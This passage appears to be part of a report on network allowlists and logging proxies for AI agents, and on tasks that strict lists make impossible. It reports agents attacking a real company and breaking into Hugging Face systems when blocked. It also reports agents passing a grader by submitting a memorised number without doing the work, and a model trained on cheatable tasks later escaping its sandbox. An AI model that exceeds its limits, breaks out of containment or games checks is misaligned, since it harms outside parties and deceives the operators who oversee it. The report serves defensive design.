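A log can also contain hostile destinations. Imam gives the example of a document with an unfamiliar upload link. If the agent follows the link during the audit, the attacker's server appears in the log beside the payment service. An operator who approves the whole log then lets the agent send data to that server permanently. Audit mode does not block the original upload either, so the agent should work with test data and credentials that are useless elsewhere.

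CNCF's *Network boundary for AI agents using NGINX and OpenTelemetry* (2026), from a foundation for cloud software, describes a proxy that logs every request so that operators can match it with the user interaction that caused it. Packet rules drop all other outgoing traffic, so the agent can't bypass the proxy's log. A switch's flow records would show only addresses, and with the example list, only the proxy's address.

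The operator can then remove doubtful entries one at a time, repeating the tasks after each removal and restoring an entry only if tasks fail without it. Other removed entries should stay out during later tests. If two sites offer the same package, the agent needs only one of them, but testing each removal with the other site still allowed would make both look unnecessary.

An audit can also miss destinations that an agent rarely needs. If 1 task in 100 requires a particular service, the chance that none of 50 audited tasks uses it is

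0.99^50 ≈ 61 percent

With 300 tasks, the chance is still about 5 percent. The agent may need some services only at the end of the month or when something goes wrong, so operators need a way to add entries later. Maiti lists temporary access during development as a practical difficulty. Temporary entries should expire automatically, because nobody is likely to notice one that stays in place.

### Tasks that the list makes impossible

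If the list blocks something a task requires, the agent has no legitimate way to finish. Anthropic asks partners who test its models to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. It warns that when a target is offline or a task can't be completed, agents often look for other ways to finish, which makes them more likely to exceed the limits of the test.

Anthropic gives no rate for this, but some incidents fit the description. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after it had trouble reaching its simulated target, and agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help with their tests. Neither case proves that a blocked task caused the behavior, since hard but solvable tasks can have the same effect. Zarov and colleagues found that in one set of programming tasks, 11 of the 19 perfect scores relied on material agents had fetched over the network.

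In the Hugging Face dataset task, agents also skipped the work. In 13 runs, they submitted the exact expected number, 79586, and passed because the grading program only checked whether the answer file contained that number. Davidovich and colleagues examined a run in which the agent never obtained the data, and suspect that the model remembered the answer from training. An operator who didn't know the correct answer might not notice such a guess, particularly if it were wrong.

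On the seven impossible tasks, the agents were refused about 10 times per run, compared with about once on tasks whose reference solution still worked. Protected folders made most of the seven tasks impossible. The refusals show that the agents persisted, but Davidovich and colleagues caution that repeated attempts do not show intent, so the figures are not evidence that the agents were trying to escape.

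Impossible tasks may do more damage during training. Anthropic found that training tasks which models can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to harmful behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In later simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the original model and several public ones did not misbehave to the same degree. This is indirect evidence about allowlists, because Anthropic chose the tasks for allowing cheating, not for being impossible.

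Operators can check whether a strict allowlist makes a task impossible before an agent starts it. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's reference solution under the strict policy and, if it failed, tried to write one that complied. Failure of the original solution also predicted which solvable tasks would become harder, since 83.5 percent of the additional failures on solvable tasks occurred on the 32 whose original solution no longer worked. Everyday jobs have no reference solution, but a staff member could test the policy by doing a typical job once from the agent's machine under the same restrictions.

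The check before each run should cover permitted connections as well as forbidden ones, because a missing permit rule or a broken mirror could otherwise make a solvable task impossible without anybody knowing. Davidovich and colleagues tested both kinds of connection and discarded any run whose setup failed a required test.

Anthropic also recommends stating network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the agent that it has no access. An agent that is told it has no access and then finds that it does may doubt that what it sees is real, which Anthropic thinks may have happened in its own incidents. An instruction also still applies when the filter has a gap. The operator can also tell the agent to stop and report what is missing if it can't finish within the limits.

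An operator can sometimes resolve a report like this without adding a rule to the access list. For the Hugging Face task, the operator could download the one missing file, check it and put it on the package mirror. The agents could then do the task.
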